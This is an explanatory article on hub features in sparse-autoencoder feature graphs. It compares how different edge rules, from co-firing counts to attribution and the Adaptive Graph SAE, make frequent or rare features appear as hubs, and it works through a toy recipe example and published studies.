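# Hub features in sparse-autoencoder feature graphs

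## SAE features, feature graphs and hubs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into thousands or millions of separate units called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script or a line break. In a feature graph, each feature is a point, and a line connects two points when the features are related by some measure, most simply when they fire on the same pieces of text. A few features often have far more connections than the rest, and these are called hubs. It is hard to say whether hubs are important, because a feature that fires all the time will coincide with many others whatever its function.

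### Tokens, activations and the autoencoder

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, commas or line breaks. At each layer, the model computes an activation vector for every token, which is a list of a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. The vector carries information about the token and the text before it, which later layers use to compute their predictions.

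The individual entries of that vector are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap a little, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

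An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each of $n$ features, where $n$ is usually many times the length of $x$. Most of these numbers come out as zero, and the resulting list $z$ is the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few features that are left:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

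Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token, $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds, and $b$ is an offset that is constant across tokens. Training adjusts all the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ over many tokens (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors). The encoder determines when a feature fires, and $d_i$ determines what it then contributes to $\hat{x}$.

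Something has to keep the code sparse. Bricken and colleagues' encoder sets negative values to zero, and their training objective adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, so that every firing has a cost. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a hard rule called TopK:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big)$$

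The encoder weights $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ produce a score for every feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. Suppose an SAE has five features, $k$ is 2, and the scores on some token are 0.2, 3.1, −0.4, 1.7 and 0.9. The code is then 0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0, and the reconstruction is $b + 3.1\,d_2 + 1.7\,d_4$. Training only has to minimise the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$, since TopK already guarantees sparsity. The main alternative, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and lets the number of active features vary from token to token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open collections of SAEs, of which two use TopK and three use JumpReLU.

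In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest SAE, and its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. About 65% of the features in that SAE were "dead", meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. A dead feature can have no edges in a graph of which features fire together, so anyone who reports the typical number of connections per feature has to say whether they counted the dead ones.

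### How often a feature fires

A feature's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. In a TopK SAE with $n$ features, $k$ features fire on each token, so the mean frequency is $k/n$. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen family of language models, includes dictionaries of about 32,000 features with $k = 50$, which gives a mean of about 0.15%, or one token in 650. Many features have frequencies that are not close to this mean.

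Bricken and colleagues published a histogram of how often the features in one of their SAEs fire, plotted on a logarithmic scale. It has two humps, one around $10^{-7}$ (one token in ten million) and one around $10^{-5}$ (one in a hundred thousand). The more frequent hump may itself be two humps, with the second near $10^{-3}$. Anecdotally, the researchers could make sense of almost all the features in the more frequent hump and almost none in the rarer one. They suspected that the rarer hump was an artefact of training.

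Bricken and colleagues also named the hump at $10^{-5}$ the "high density cluster". The name is confusing today because *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens, ten thousand times as often. Cut-offs at the low end also conflict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives 0.01% as an example threshold below which a feature may count as dead, but advises researchers to adapt it to the case. Applied to Bricken and colleagues' SAE, that threshold would count as dead many of the features in the hump that they could interpret.

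Features in more recent SAEs tend to fire much more often than those in that histogram. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), the median feature of a TopK SAE with 32 active features per token fired on 0.43% of tokens. Dense features are still a small minority. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, aimed for fewer than 2% of features to fire on more than 10% of tokens. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced the JumpReLU design, found that fewer than 0.06% of features fired that often.

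Features in that minority can fire on nearly every input, though. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) recorded how often the most frequent feature fired in each of more than 600 SAEs. The median was about 60% of inputs for TopK SAEs and 99% or more for JumpReLU and several other designs. Most SAEs had only a few features that fired on more than 90% of inputs, but in one JumpReLU SAE such features made up a tenth of the dictionary.

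Some of this unevenness must come from language itself, since line breaks are common and San Francisco landmarks are rare. For this reason, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, gives those features power-law frequencies by default, so that the feature at rank $i$ fires with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. A feature's frequency therefore also depends on the text used to measure it. A line-break feature would probably fire more on poems or source code than on a novel.

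### Nodes, edges and degree

A graph consists of nodes and of edges between pairs of nodes. In a feature graph the nodes are SAE features, and an edge rule decides which pairs get an edge. The simplest rule counts the tokens on which both features are active:

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{t} a_i(t)\, a_j(t)$$

where $a_i(t)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active on token $t$ and 0 if it is not. Two features get an edge when $w_{ij}$ reaches some threshold. Other rules correlate the strengths of activation, predict one feature from another, or change one feature inside the model and measure what happens to the other. If the graph keeps the number $w_{ij}$ on the edge, the edge is weighted.

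Firing together is symmetrical, so the edge has no direction. A directed edge, drawn as an arrow, can record a relation that is not symmetrical. For example, text that activates a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge will probably also activate a feature for landmarks, if the SAE has one, but most text about landmarks is about other landmarks. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) draws "feature families" this way, with arrows that typically run from the general concept to the specific one. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train the SAE and its graph together, so that a specific feature can have several broader "parents", or none.

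The degree of a node is the number of its edges. In a directed graph, the in-degree counts incoming edges and the out-degree counts outgoing edges, so a broad concept with many special cases would have a high out-degree in a feature family. A hub is a node with a far higher degree than most nodes in the same graph, though there is no agreed threshold. People sometimes call a feature linked to a large share of the graph a "mega-hub", a term that also has no fixed definition.

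### Six features on eight tokens

The example text is a short ingredient list with the title "Soup" on the first line, "2 leeks" on the second and "3 carrots" on the third. It has eight tokens, including three line breaks. The table marks the tokens on which each of six invented features fires. The line-break feature fires on every break and on the token right after it. Such a feature is plausible because Sun and colleagues found features in a real model whose activity tracks the distance from the last line break.

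| Feature | Soup | (break) | 2 | leeks | (break) | 3 | carrots | (break) | Tokens active | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | | ● | ● | | ● | ● | | ● | 5 | 4 |
| Quantity comes next | | ● | | | ● | | | ● | 3 | 2 |
| Recipe title | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | 3 | 1 |
| End of an ingredient | | | | | ● | | | ● | 2 | 2 |
| Number | | | ● | | | ● | | | 2 | 1 |
| Vegetable | | | | ● | | | ● | | 2 | 0 |

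An edge joins any two features that fire together on at least two tokens. The line-break feature shares three tokens with "quantity comes next" and two each with "recipe title", "end of an ingredient" and "number". The only other edge joins "quantity comes next" to "end of an ingredient". So the line-break feature is the hub, with four of the graph's five edges, and the vegetable feature, which is closest to what the list is about, has none.

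The line-break feature's degree of 4 may reflect a role in the model. A line break ends one ingredient and signals that the next quantity is coming, so a model that predicts such lists well would benefit from tracking where lines begin. But the feature also fires on five tokens out of eight, which alone would account for most of its edges. A feature that fired on five tokens picked at random would have 2.5 edges on average, more than any of the other five features in the table. The two explanations could both be true, and the graph would look the same either way. Shen and colleagues warn about this problem in their own setting, where features that merely occur together can be mistaken for parent and child. Finding out whether the model uses the line-break feature requires a different test, such as removing the feature's contribution and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting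 the numbers.

Researchers treat hubs and frequent features in quite different ways. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that features which occur together also lie near each other in the space of directions, with mathematics and code features forming a "lobe". This makes it natural to interpret a hub as an organising concept. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of biological cells, reports a feature with 2,138 edges where the median is 284, and suggests that hubs are "major computational bottlenecks". If they are, researchers may want to intervene on them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies whether statistics that take little compute, including which other features a feature fires with, can predict the side effects of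 steering (changing the model's behaviour through that feature). *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark built on 205 hand-picked features, excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens because results for features that are nearly always on could be hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, think that dense (frequently active) features serve a function in the model and "should not be dismissed as training noise".

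## How edges are drawn and what degree counts

Counting shared tokens makes the line-break feature the hub of the soup recipe's graph, with four edges. Under another formula applied to the same eight tokens, it loses three or all four of those edges, and a different feature can become the hub. A degree therefore means little unless the edge rule is stated. There are several families of edge rule, and a feature that fires often tends to get many edges under some and very few under others.

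### Firing together

Suppose feature $i$ fires on $n_i$ tokens, feature $j$ fires on $n_j$, and both fire on $n_{ij}$, out of $N$ tokens in all. The raw count $n_{ij}$ grows with both frequencies, so researchers usually divide it by something. Three common choices are

$$J_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,n_j},\qquad C_{i\subset j}=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}.$$

$J$ is the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. $L$ is the lift, which compares the number of shared tokens with the number that two independent features would share. $C$ is the containment of $i$ in $j$, the share of $i$'s tokens on which $j$ also fires. Only containment depends on the order of $i$ and $j$.

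In the soup recipe, "quantity comes next" fires on three of the line-break feature's five tokens and nowhere else, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/5. The similarity between "quantity comes next" and "end of an ingredient" is 2/3. If an edge requires a similarity of at least 0.5, these are the only two edges, and "quantity comes next" is the hub. If an edge instead requires a lift of at least 2, only the second edge remains, because the line-break feature fires on five of the eight tokens and so cannot have a lift above 8/5 with any feature. If edges are based on containment, the line-break feature is the hub again, because three features fire only on tokens where it fires, and no other feature in the recipe contains more than one.

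In work from a 2024 summer research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom built Jaccard graphs for SAEs on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They had noticed that a few features fire on very many tokens, and they wanted a score that would not be high just because one feature's many tokens included another's. Jaccard similarity meets this need because it can't exceed the lower of the two features' frequencies divided by the higher. If one feature fires on half of all tokens and another on 0.5%, their score is at most 0.01, even if the fir​st feature fires every time the second does.

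The normalised graph still had very many weak edges, and its nodes had high degrees. Clarke and colleagues therefore raised the threshold until the largest connected group had no more than 200 features, which left most features with no edges at all. On Gemma-2-2B they also had to ignore special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, because so many features fired together on them that the threshold came out very high. With a threshold chosen this way, an edge in one SAE may represent a much stronger association than an edge in another, so their degrees are hard to compare.

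*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) reports that these graphs contain "hub-and-spoke" subgraphs, in which one feature connects to several others. If the spokes never fire together, the Jaccard rule limits how many a hub can have. At a threshold of $\tau$, each spoke must fire on at least a fraction $\tau$ of the hub's tokens. Since these tokens cannot overlap between spokes, the hub can have at most $1/\tau$ spokes, or ten at a threshold of 0.1. A Jaccard hub with hundreds of edges must therefore have neighbours that also fire with one another, so it belongs to a dense cluster.

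The centre of a cluster need not be a broader concept either. Clarke describes one case in a comment on *Broken Latents*, a post about SAE features that fire together. The apparent parent of features for days of the week, such as "Monday", tracks whether the token contains a space rather than the concept "day of the week". Other clusters that Clarke and colleagues found have no obvious centre. In one, a feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of" fire together on phrases in between, such as "many of", and the balance between them shifts as the phrase approaches "almost all of".

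Lift has the opposite bias from a raw count and favors rare features. Two features that each fire on ten tokens in a million and happen to share one have a lift of 10,000, so a single coincidence can produce a strong edge. An always-active feature has a lift of exactly 1 with every other feature. A researcher who uses lift would normally also require a minimum number of shared tokens.

Edges and degree also depend on the unit of text. Winnicki and colleagues count a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passes a threshold, and present in a paragraph or chapter if it is present in any of its sentences. They then calculate Jaccard similarities at each level. Two features that never fire in the same sentence can have an edge in the chapter graph. A high degree in that graph mostly means that a feature belongs to the same topics as many others. Winnicki and colleagues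 built these graphs from a biology textbook after removing punctuation-like and boilerplate features, so the graphs cannot show whether such features would have become hubs.

### Containment and feature families

A containment graph has an arrow from feature $j$ to feature $i$ whenever $C_{i\subset j}$ is high, say above 0.9, so arrows run from broader features to the ones they contain. A feature's out-degree is the number of other features that fire almost only where it fires. This number should be large for a broad concept such as landmarks.

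An always-active feature passes the same test as a parent of every other feature in the dictionary, whatever it means. More generally, if $i$ and $j$ are independent, $C_{i\subset j}$ is the fraction of tokens on which $j$ fires. An independent parent therefore passes a threshold of 0.9 only if it fires on at least 90% of tokens, but it needs to fire on only 10% to pass a threshold of 0.1.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a threshold of 0.1 to build its feature families. Its SAEs take in whole abstracts of scientific papers, so a feature's frequency is the share of abstracts that activate it. The researchers kept only features whose labels predicted their activations well. They divided each pair's shared count by one feature's frequency to get the containment, and dropped values below 0.1. They then built a maximum spanning tree from the remaining edges. This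 is the set of edges with the highest total weight that connects the features without forming a loop. They pointed every edge in the tree from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one.

Frequent features are therefore parents by construction. The direction of an arrow is not evidence that its source is the more general concept, since the researchers would have drawn it the same way for any two features with those frequencies. A tree can still have hubs, because all 999 edges of a 1,000-node tree can meet at one node. If the tree uses the larger of the two containment values for each pair, an always-active feature has the maximum weight of 1 with every other feature, so no tree has a higher total weight than a star centered on that feature.

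The study supports its feature families by showing that child features fire with their parent far more often than with each other. The median ratio was about 11 in one SAE trained on astronomy abstracts, but only 1.2 in one trained on computer science abstracts. Independent features would also give a ratio of 11 if the parent fired 11 times as often as its children. The stronger evidence is that a language model could use one description of a whole family to predict which abstracts would activate it, although the families tested were made up of features that already had good labels.

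### Correlation between neighbouring layers

Firing is a yes-or-no matter in all these formulas. The Pearson correlation also uses the strength of the activations:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t \big(z_i(t)-\bar z_i\big)\big(z_j(t)-\bar z_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(z_i(t)-\bar z_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(z_j(t)-\bar z_j\big)^2}}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the mean of the activation $z_i(t)$ over all tokens. The formula is symmetric, but *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) applied it to features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small, which have a natural direction from the earlier layer to the later one. With 24,576 features in each of 12 layers, there were more than 6 billion pairs to compare. Even with 10 million tokens, at least 86% of feature pairs in one pair of layers fired together ten times or fewer.

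A correlation close to 1 usually means that the later layer contains the same feature. Balcells and colleagues traced a feature for panic from the first layer to the sixth, with correlations of at least 0.96 at every step. They set the threshold for such copies at 0.95 after an experimenter compared the labels of pairs with various correlations. At that threshold a feature has few neighbours. To find a substantial number of features with more than ten neighbours, they had to lower the threshold to 0.2 or below. Most of a hub's edges in a correlation graph are therefore weak.

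A difference in firing frequency limits the correlation between two features, much as it limits their Jaccard similarity. If one feature fires on 50% of tokens, another on 0.5%, and both are simply on or off, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.07. Real activations vary in strength, so the correlation can be higher if the dense feature becomes much stronger whenever the rare one fires.

Balcells and colleagues also calculated two measures they call necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the upstream feature fired when the downstream one did, and sufficiency is how often the downstream feature fired when the upstream one did. Both are containments measured across layers. They help identify features that behave like logic gates. For example, a feature for Estonia in the third layer fires almost only when two features in the second layer fire, one for Baltic places and one for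 place names with an emphasis on Estonia.

An upstream feature that is always on would be necessary for everything downstream of it. Balcells and colleagues made this less likely by counting a feature as active only when it reached 20% of its own maximum activation. This excludes steady, weak activation, but a feature that is strong nearly all the time would still pass the threshold.

### Conditional dependence

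Two features can correlate only because both depend on a third. In a page of source code, a feature for indentation and a feature for closing brackets may both fire near line breaks and otherwise have nothing to do with each other. A conditional dependence graph tries to remove such indirect edges. The usual method is nodewise LASSO, a set of linear regressions with one regression for each feature. For feature $i$, it finds the coefficients $\beta_{ij}$ that minimise

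$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{t}\Big(z_i(t)-\sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}\,z_j(t)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\lvert\beta_{ij}\rvert,$$

with all activations measured from their means. The first term is the prediction error. The second makes every non-zero coefficient costly, so most of them become exactly zero. An edge joins $i$ and $j$ if either feature has a non-zero coefficient in the other's regression or, under a stricter version of the rule, if both do. The edge has no direction. A high degree means that many features help to predict this one, or that it helps to predict many of them, when all the others are already available as predictors.

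With normally distributed data, a missing edge means that the two features are independent once the rest are known. SAE activations are mostly zeros with occasional large values, so the regression captures only linear prediction. LASSO tends to keep one of several near-identical predictors and drop the others, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Copies of the same feature may therefore have very different degrees.

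The penalty also favours features with large, frequent activations as predictors, unless the researcher first rescales all features to the same variance. These features need only small coefficients to have a given effect on the prediction, and small coefficients are penalised less.

A linear structural model adds directions to the same idea. It treats each feature as a weighted sum of its parents plus noise and requires that the arrows never form a loop:

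$$z_j=\sum_i W_{ij}\,z_i+\varepsilon_j,\qquad h(W)=\operatorname{tr}\!\big(e^{W\circ W}\big)-n=0$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from $i$ to $j$, $n$ is the number of features, and $W\circ W$ squares every entry. The function $h$ comes from the NOTEARS method. The powers in the expanded exponential add up the weights of all closed paths through the graph, so $h$ is zero only if there are none. Because $h$ is smooth, a computer can start with all possible arrows and gradually push $h$ towards zero while fitting the data, without searching every possible ordering of the features. A feature's out-degree is then the number of features it directly helps to explain in the fitted model.

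Features in the same SAE are all computed at once from the same activation vector, so an arrow between two of them cannot mean that one causes the other in the ordinary sense. The direction of an arrow can also be an effect of units. For two correlated features and a small penalty, an arrow from $i$ to $j$ leaves a total error of $\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2(1-r^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a feature. The opposite arrow leaves $\sigma_j^2+\sigma_i^2(1-r^2)$. The first total is smaller whenever $j$ has the larger variance, so the model points the arrow at the feature that varies more. In unscaled data, features with large and frequent activations would therefore tend to have incoming arrows. In the feature families of the astronomy and computer science SAEs, however, the most frequent features have the outgoing arrows. If all features have equal variance, the two totals are the same,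 and the data for that pair give no reason to prefer either direction.

### Decoder similarity

One can also ignore the text entirely and compare the directions that the features add to the reconstruction:

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

Laptev and colleagues (2025) match features across layers by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The order of the layers determines the direction of each edge. A feature has a high degree when its decoder vector overlaps in direction with those of many other features.

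The formula does not include how often a feature fires, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens can be a hub, and one that fires on every token can have no edges. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 is far from what chance would give. However, the SAE's directions are not random, and features that share a direction may fire on different text.

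Balcells and colleagues tried cosine similarity early on but dropped it because the results were not promising. They point out that the model may reorganise its internal space between layers, so the same direction may mean different things in different layers. That objection does not apply within a single layer, but cosine similarity still does not measure whether the model uses two features together.

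### Effects inside the model

None of these rules involves changing anything in the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, estimate what would happen if one did. They start with a particular task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and choose a number $m$ that measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. They then estimate how much a change in an upstream feature $u$ would affect $m$ by way of a downstream feature $d$:

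$$w_{u\to d}\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_d}\cdot\frac{\partial z_d}{\partial z_u}\cdot\big(z_u'-z_u\big)$$

The last factor is the size of the change in the feature's activation, where $z_u'$ might be its activation on a contrasting prompt with a plural subject instead of a singular one. The middle factor converts this change into a change in $d$, and the first factor converts the change in $d$ into a change in the output. The graph includes an edge only if the result is large. A feature with high out-degree influences this answer through many other features, while a feature with high in-degree is one through which many others influence it.

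Such a graph depends on the prompts and on the choice of $m$. A feature can be a hub for verb agreement and be absent from the graph for another task. Firing often does not by itself give a feature more edges. If a feature is equally active on the singular and the plural prompt, $z_u'-z_u$ is zero and the feature has no outgoing edges, however important it may be to the model overall. If the researcher sets $z_u'$ to zero instead, the same feature may have many outgoing edges.

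The product of slopes is an approximation that can fail when a change is large. Balcells and colleagues removed features to check their correlation graph. They ran the model, encoded one layer's activations with the SAE, set one feature to zero, and rebuilt the activations from the rest. They then added back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so the removed feature was the only difference, and measured how much each chosen feature in the next layer changed. For all four of their measures, pairs with higher similarity had larger effects on average, though Jaccard similarity was the weakest predictor. They conclude that their measures are weak indicators of a causal effect. The check covered a small sample of pairs because each removal requires its own run of the model.

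Winnicki and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, based on a transcoder, a sparse network trained to map one layer's activations to the next layer's. Each of its units reads certain directions in the first layer and writes others in the second. If a unit reads one SAE feature's direction and writes another's, the two features can have an edge, which appears in the graph for a given sentence when both features and the unit are active there. This is more specific than a correlation because there is a path from one feature to the other, but the path runs through the transcoder, which only approximates the model.

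### The Adaptive Graph SAE

All of these rules apply to an SAE after training. The Adaptive Graph SAE, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead alternates between building a graph from the current features and retraining the features to fit that graph better. It rebuilds the graph from scratch each time. Each feature can have either no parents or a parent set $P$ of up to three features. A parent set has to pass four tests.

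The first is coverage. On at least 40% of the tokens where the child fires, all its parents must fire as well:

$$\Pr\big(\text{all of } P \text{ active}\mid c \text{ active}\big)\ge 0.40$$

For a single parent, this criterion is the same as containment. On its own, it would accept an always-active feature as a parent of every other feature, since that feature is active whenever any child is. It would even accept an unrelated feature that fires on 40% of tokens. Requiring several parents does not help, because adding an always-active feature to a good parent set leaves the coverage unchanged.

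The second test compares what the features contribute to the reconstruction. Shen and colleagues call it representational support, and its score is

$$S_{\mathrm{rep}}(c,P)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert z_c d_c-\sum_{p\in P}z_p d_p\big\rVert^2 \,\Big|\, c \text{ active}\Big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z_c d_c\rVert^2 \,\big|\, c \text{ active}\big]}.$$

If the parents' contributions add up to exactly the child's contribution, the score is 1. If they are no better than nothing, it is 0, and it can be negative. Suppose the child always fires with strength 1, and a single parent fires with strength $s$ in a direction whose cosine with the child's direction is $\cos\theta$. All directions in this SAE have length 1, so the score works out as

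$$S_{\mathrm{rep}}=2s\cos\theta-s^2.$$

An always-active feature unrelated to the child will usually be nearly orthogonal to it, with $\cos\theta$ close to 0. Its score as a parent is then about $-s^2$, so it fails. Adding it to a good parent set also lowers the score, because its contribution moves the sum away from the child. Even a related parent can fail if it is too strong. When $\cos\theta=0.6$, a parent scores 0.36 at strength 0.6 but −0.45 at strength 1.5.

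This protection depends only on direction and strength. The test doesn't compare how often the parent fires when the child does with how often it fires overall. An always-active feature with a cosine of 0.3 to some child and a strength of 0.3 would score 0.09. The required minimum is at least 0.01, and Shen and colleagues raise it where needed to exceed almost all the scores of random and deliberately wrong parents. A dense feature whose direction overlapped with many others could therefore still collect many children.

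The third test, which they call innovation, concerns the child. Let $E(S)$ be the smallest error with which the features in a set $S$ can rebuild the model's activation vector on tokens where the child and all its parents fire. The score is the improvement that the child brings, as a share of the error with no features at all:

$$S_{\mathrm{inn}}(c,P)=\frac{E(P)-E(P\cup\{c\})}{E(\varnothing)}$$

It must be at least 0.0003, which mainly excludes children that duplicate what their parents already provide.

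Finally, the complete parent set must have a match score at least 0.001 higher than that of every smaller set made from the same parents and every other set of the same size in the search. This rules out sets that include an always-active parent that adds nothing to the score, since the same set without that parent matches just as well. The algorithm then accepts the remaining sets in order of match score, best first, and skips any that would create a loop.

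Feature 7707 in the finished SAE shows how the tests work together. It fires on references to appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents fire on appellate expressions, on the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on terms for the parties in litigation. All three parents fire on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fires, and the child fires on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents do. No single parent predicts the child nearly as precisely. The litigation feature fires on roughly 10,000 of 4.9 million tokens (about 0.2%), and the child fires on fewer than 5% of those 10,000. Even this parent is sparse, so the example doesn't test how the rule handles dense features.

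The toy model that Shen and colleagues use as a test does not contain one either; its most frequent features are active 20% of the time. The model has 24 artificial features with known parents, and the Adaptive Graph SAE recovered every parent set. It also rejected 32 plausible but incorrect candidate parents, including features that fire on 70% of a child's tokens.

The main graph comes from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and has 30,720 features in four dictionaries of different sizes. Of these features, 64.82% are isolated, with neither parents nor children. Another 12.09% have children but no parents, 17.65% have one parent, and 5.44% have two or three. The parent sets add up to 9,192 edges from 6,096 different parents, an average of about 1.5 children per parent.

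Shen and colleagues do not report how the children are distributed among the parents in the main text or appendices. The average does not rule out a hub, since one parent could have about 3,000 children if every other parent had one. In the smallest dictionary, 41.41% of features have at least one child, compared with 7.56% in the largest. Each dictionary has about 50 active features per token, so the average feature fires on about 2.4% of tokens in the smallest and 0.3% in the largest. Shen and colleagues explain the difference in parent share by noting that features in small dictionaries tend to be broader, but those features also fire more often.

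To test whether learning the graph during training helps, the learned graph is compared with a post-hoc graph built from ordinary SAEs after training. The post-hoc rule takes the cosine similarity between a parent's and a child's activations on tokens where the child fires, then multiplies it by the child's maximum activation divided by the parent's. Each child keeps up to three parents that score at least 0.6. A parent with a constant activation can score high under this rule. If a child's activations are spread evenly between zero and its maximum, their cosine similarity with a constant is 0.87, which is enough for an edge unless the parent's maximum is much larger than the child's.

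Shen and colleagues then tested samples of edges from both graphs on text that neither had used:

| Relations that passed (%) | Adaptive Graph SAE | Post-hoc graph |
|---|---|---|
| One parent: parent predicts the child's contribution better than rivals do | 99.75 | 71.50 |
| One parent: child adds to the reconstruction | 97.00 | 75.50 |
| One parent: a language model judges the child to be a special case | 76.88 | 69.13 |
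| Several parents: they predict the child's contribution better than rivals do | 97.00 | 32.63 |
| Several parents: child adds to the reconstruction | 91.88 | 65.75 |
| Several parents: a language model judges that they jointly cover the child | 75.00 | 58.25 |
| All three tests, all sampled relations | 69.56 | 40.63 |

The Adaptive Graph SAE has its largest leads on tests that closely resemble the ones it used to choose its edges. Its edges also pass on new text, which is reassuring, but a graph built by another rule starts at a disadvantage on these tests. The language model's judgement is more independent, because the model was given only labels and example texts, without being told which method had produced them. By that judgement, the lead is about 8 points for single parents and 17 for multiple parents, though roughly a quarter of the learned edges failed.

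### Capped lists and uncapped hubs

The Adaptive Graph SAE limits each child to three parents but doesn't limit how many children a parent can have. Many feature graphs have the same asymmetry. Similarity scores produce millions of weak edges, so researchers often link each feature only to its $k$ strongest neighbours. This limits each feature's own list of neighbours to $k$, but not the number of other features' lists it can appear in.

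Suppose each of 10,000 features is linked to its five highest-scoring neighbours. A feature then receives five links on average, but one that appears on every other feature's list receives 9,999. The choice of score determines which features appear on the most lists. An always-active feature comes first on every list under containment but would rarely appear on any under lift.

Winnicki and colleagues keep each feature's strong neighbours and then make the graph symmetrical, which can be done in two ways. In the example, each feature chooses five neighbours. If an edge needs only one of the two features to choose the other, every feature has a degree of at least five, the mean degree is at most ten, and the hub keeps all its edges. If both features must choose each other, no feature can have a degree above five, so the graph has no large hubs, whatever the data.

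The problem also occurs when each feature is matched to only one other. To study how features split as an SAE grows, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* matches each feature in a larger SAE to the feature in a smaller SAE with the most similar direction. A feature in the smaller SAE can be the match for dozens of features in the larger one, either because its concept split into many or only because its direction is near the middle of a crowded region.

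### Degree under each rule

| Edge rule | What a high degree means | Likely hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count of shared tokens | Shares many tokens with many features | Features that fire often |
| Jaccard similarity | Fires on nearly the same tokens as many features | Members of tight clusters with similar frequencies |
| Lift | Meets many features more often than independent features would | Rare features, some through chance coincidences |
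| Containment, including feature families | Many features fire mostly where it fires | Broad concepts and always-active features |
| Correlation between layers | Rises and falls with many features in the next layer | Features with several close relatives, mostly at low thresholds |
| Nodewise LASSO | Improves the prediction of many features, or many improve its own | Features that link several groups, and high-variance features in unscaled data |
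| Linear structural model | Out-degree: helps to explain many features. In-degree: many help to explain it | High-variance features with many incoming arrows in unscaled data |
| Decoder cosine similarity | Its direction overlaps with many others | Features in crowded regions, however rarely they fire |
| Attribution or ablation | Changes many other features on the chosen prompts | Features on the way to the measured output |
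| Adaptive Graph SAE | Out-degree: its contribution helps to match that of many children | Broader features whose directions overlap with many narrower ones |

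## Measured degree distributions

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Ihor Kendiukhov reports an unusually complete set of degree counts for a model of biological cells. Kendiukhov removed 4,065 SAE features one at a time and counted how many later features each removal changed. Most features had a few hundred edges, and the largest hub had 2,138. These counts fit a much milder skew than a power law, under which a few nodes can have thousands of times more edges than a typical one. Kendiukhov nonetheless calls the distribution "reminiscent of" scale-free networks, whose degrees follow a power law. For language models, researchers have published only parts of the degree distribution, and these depend heavily on the threshold for counting an edge.

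### The single-cell circuit map

Geneformer is a transformer whose tokens are genes and whose input is the gene activity of a single cell. Kendiukhov's SAEs for it have 4,608 features per layer, of which 32 fire on each token. The circuit map starts from the layer-5 features that fire on at least 0.1% of tokens. For each one, Kendiukhov set the activation to zero, ran the rest of the model on 20 cells from K562 (a leukaemia cell line), and encoded the activations at layers 6, 11 and 17. Kendiukhov drew an edge to a downstream feature if its activation changed by more than half a standard deviation and a measure of the change's consistency exceeded 0.7.

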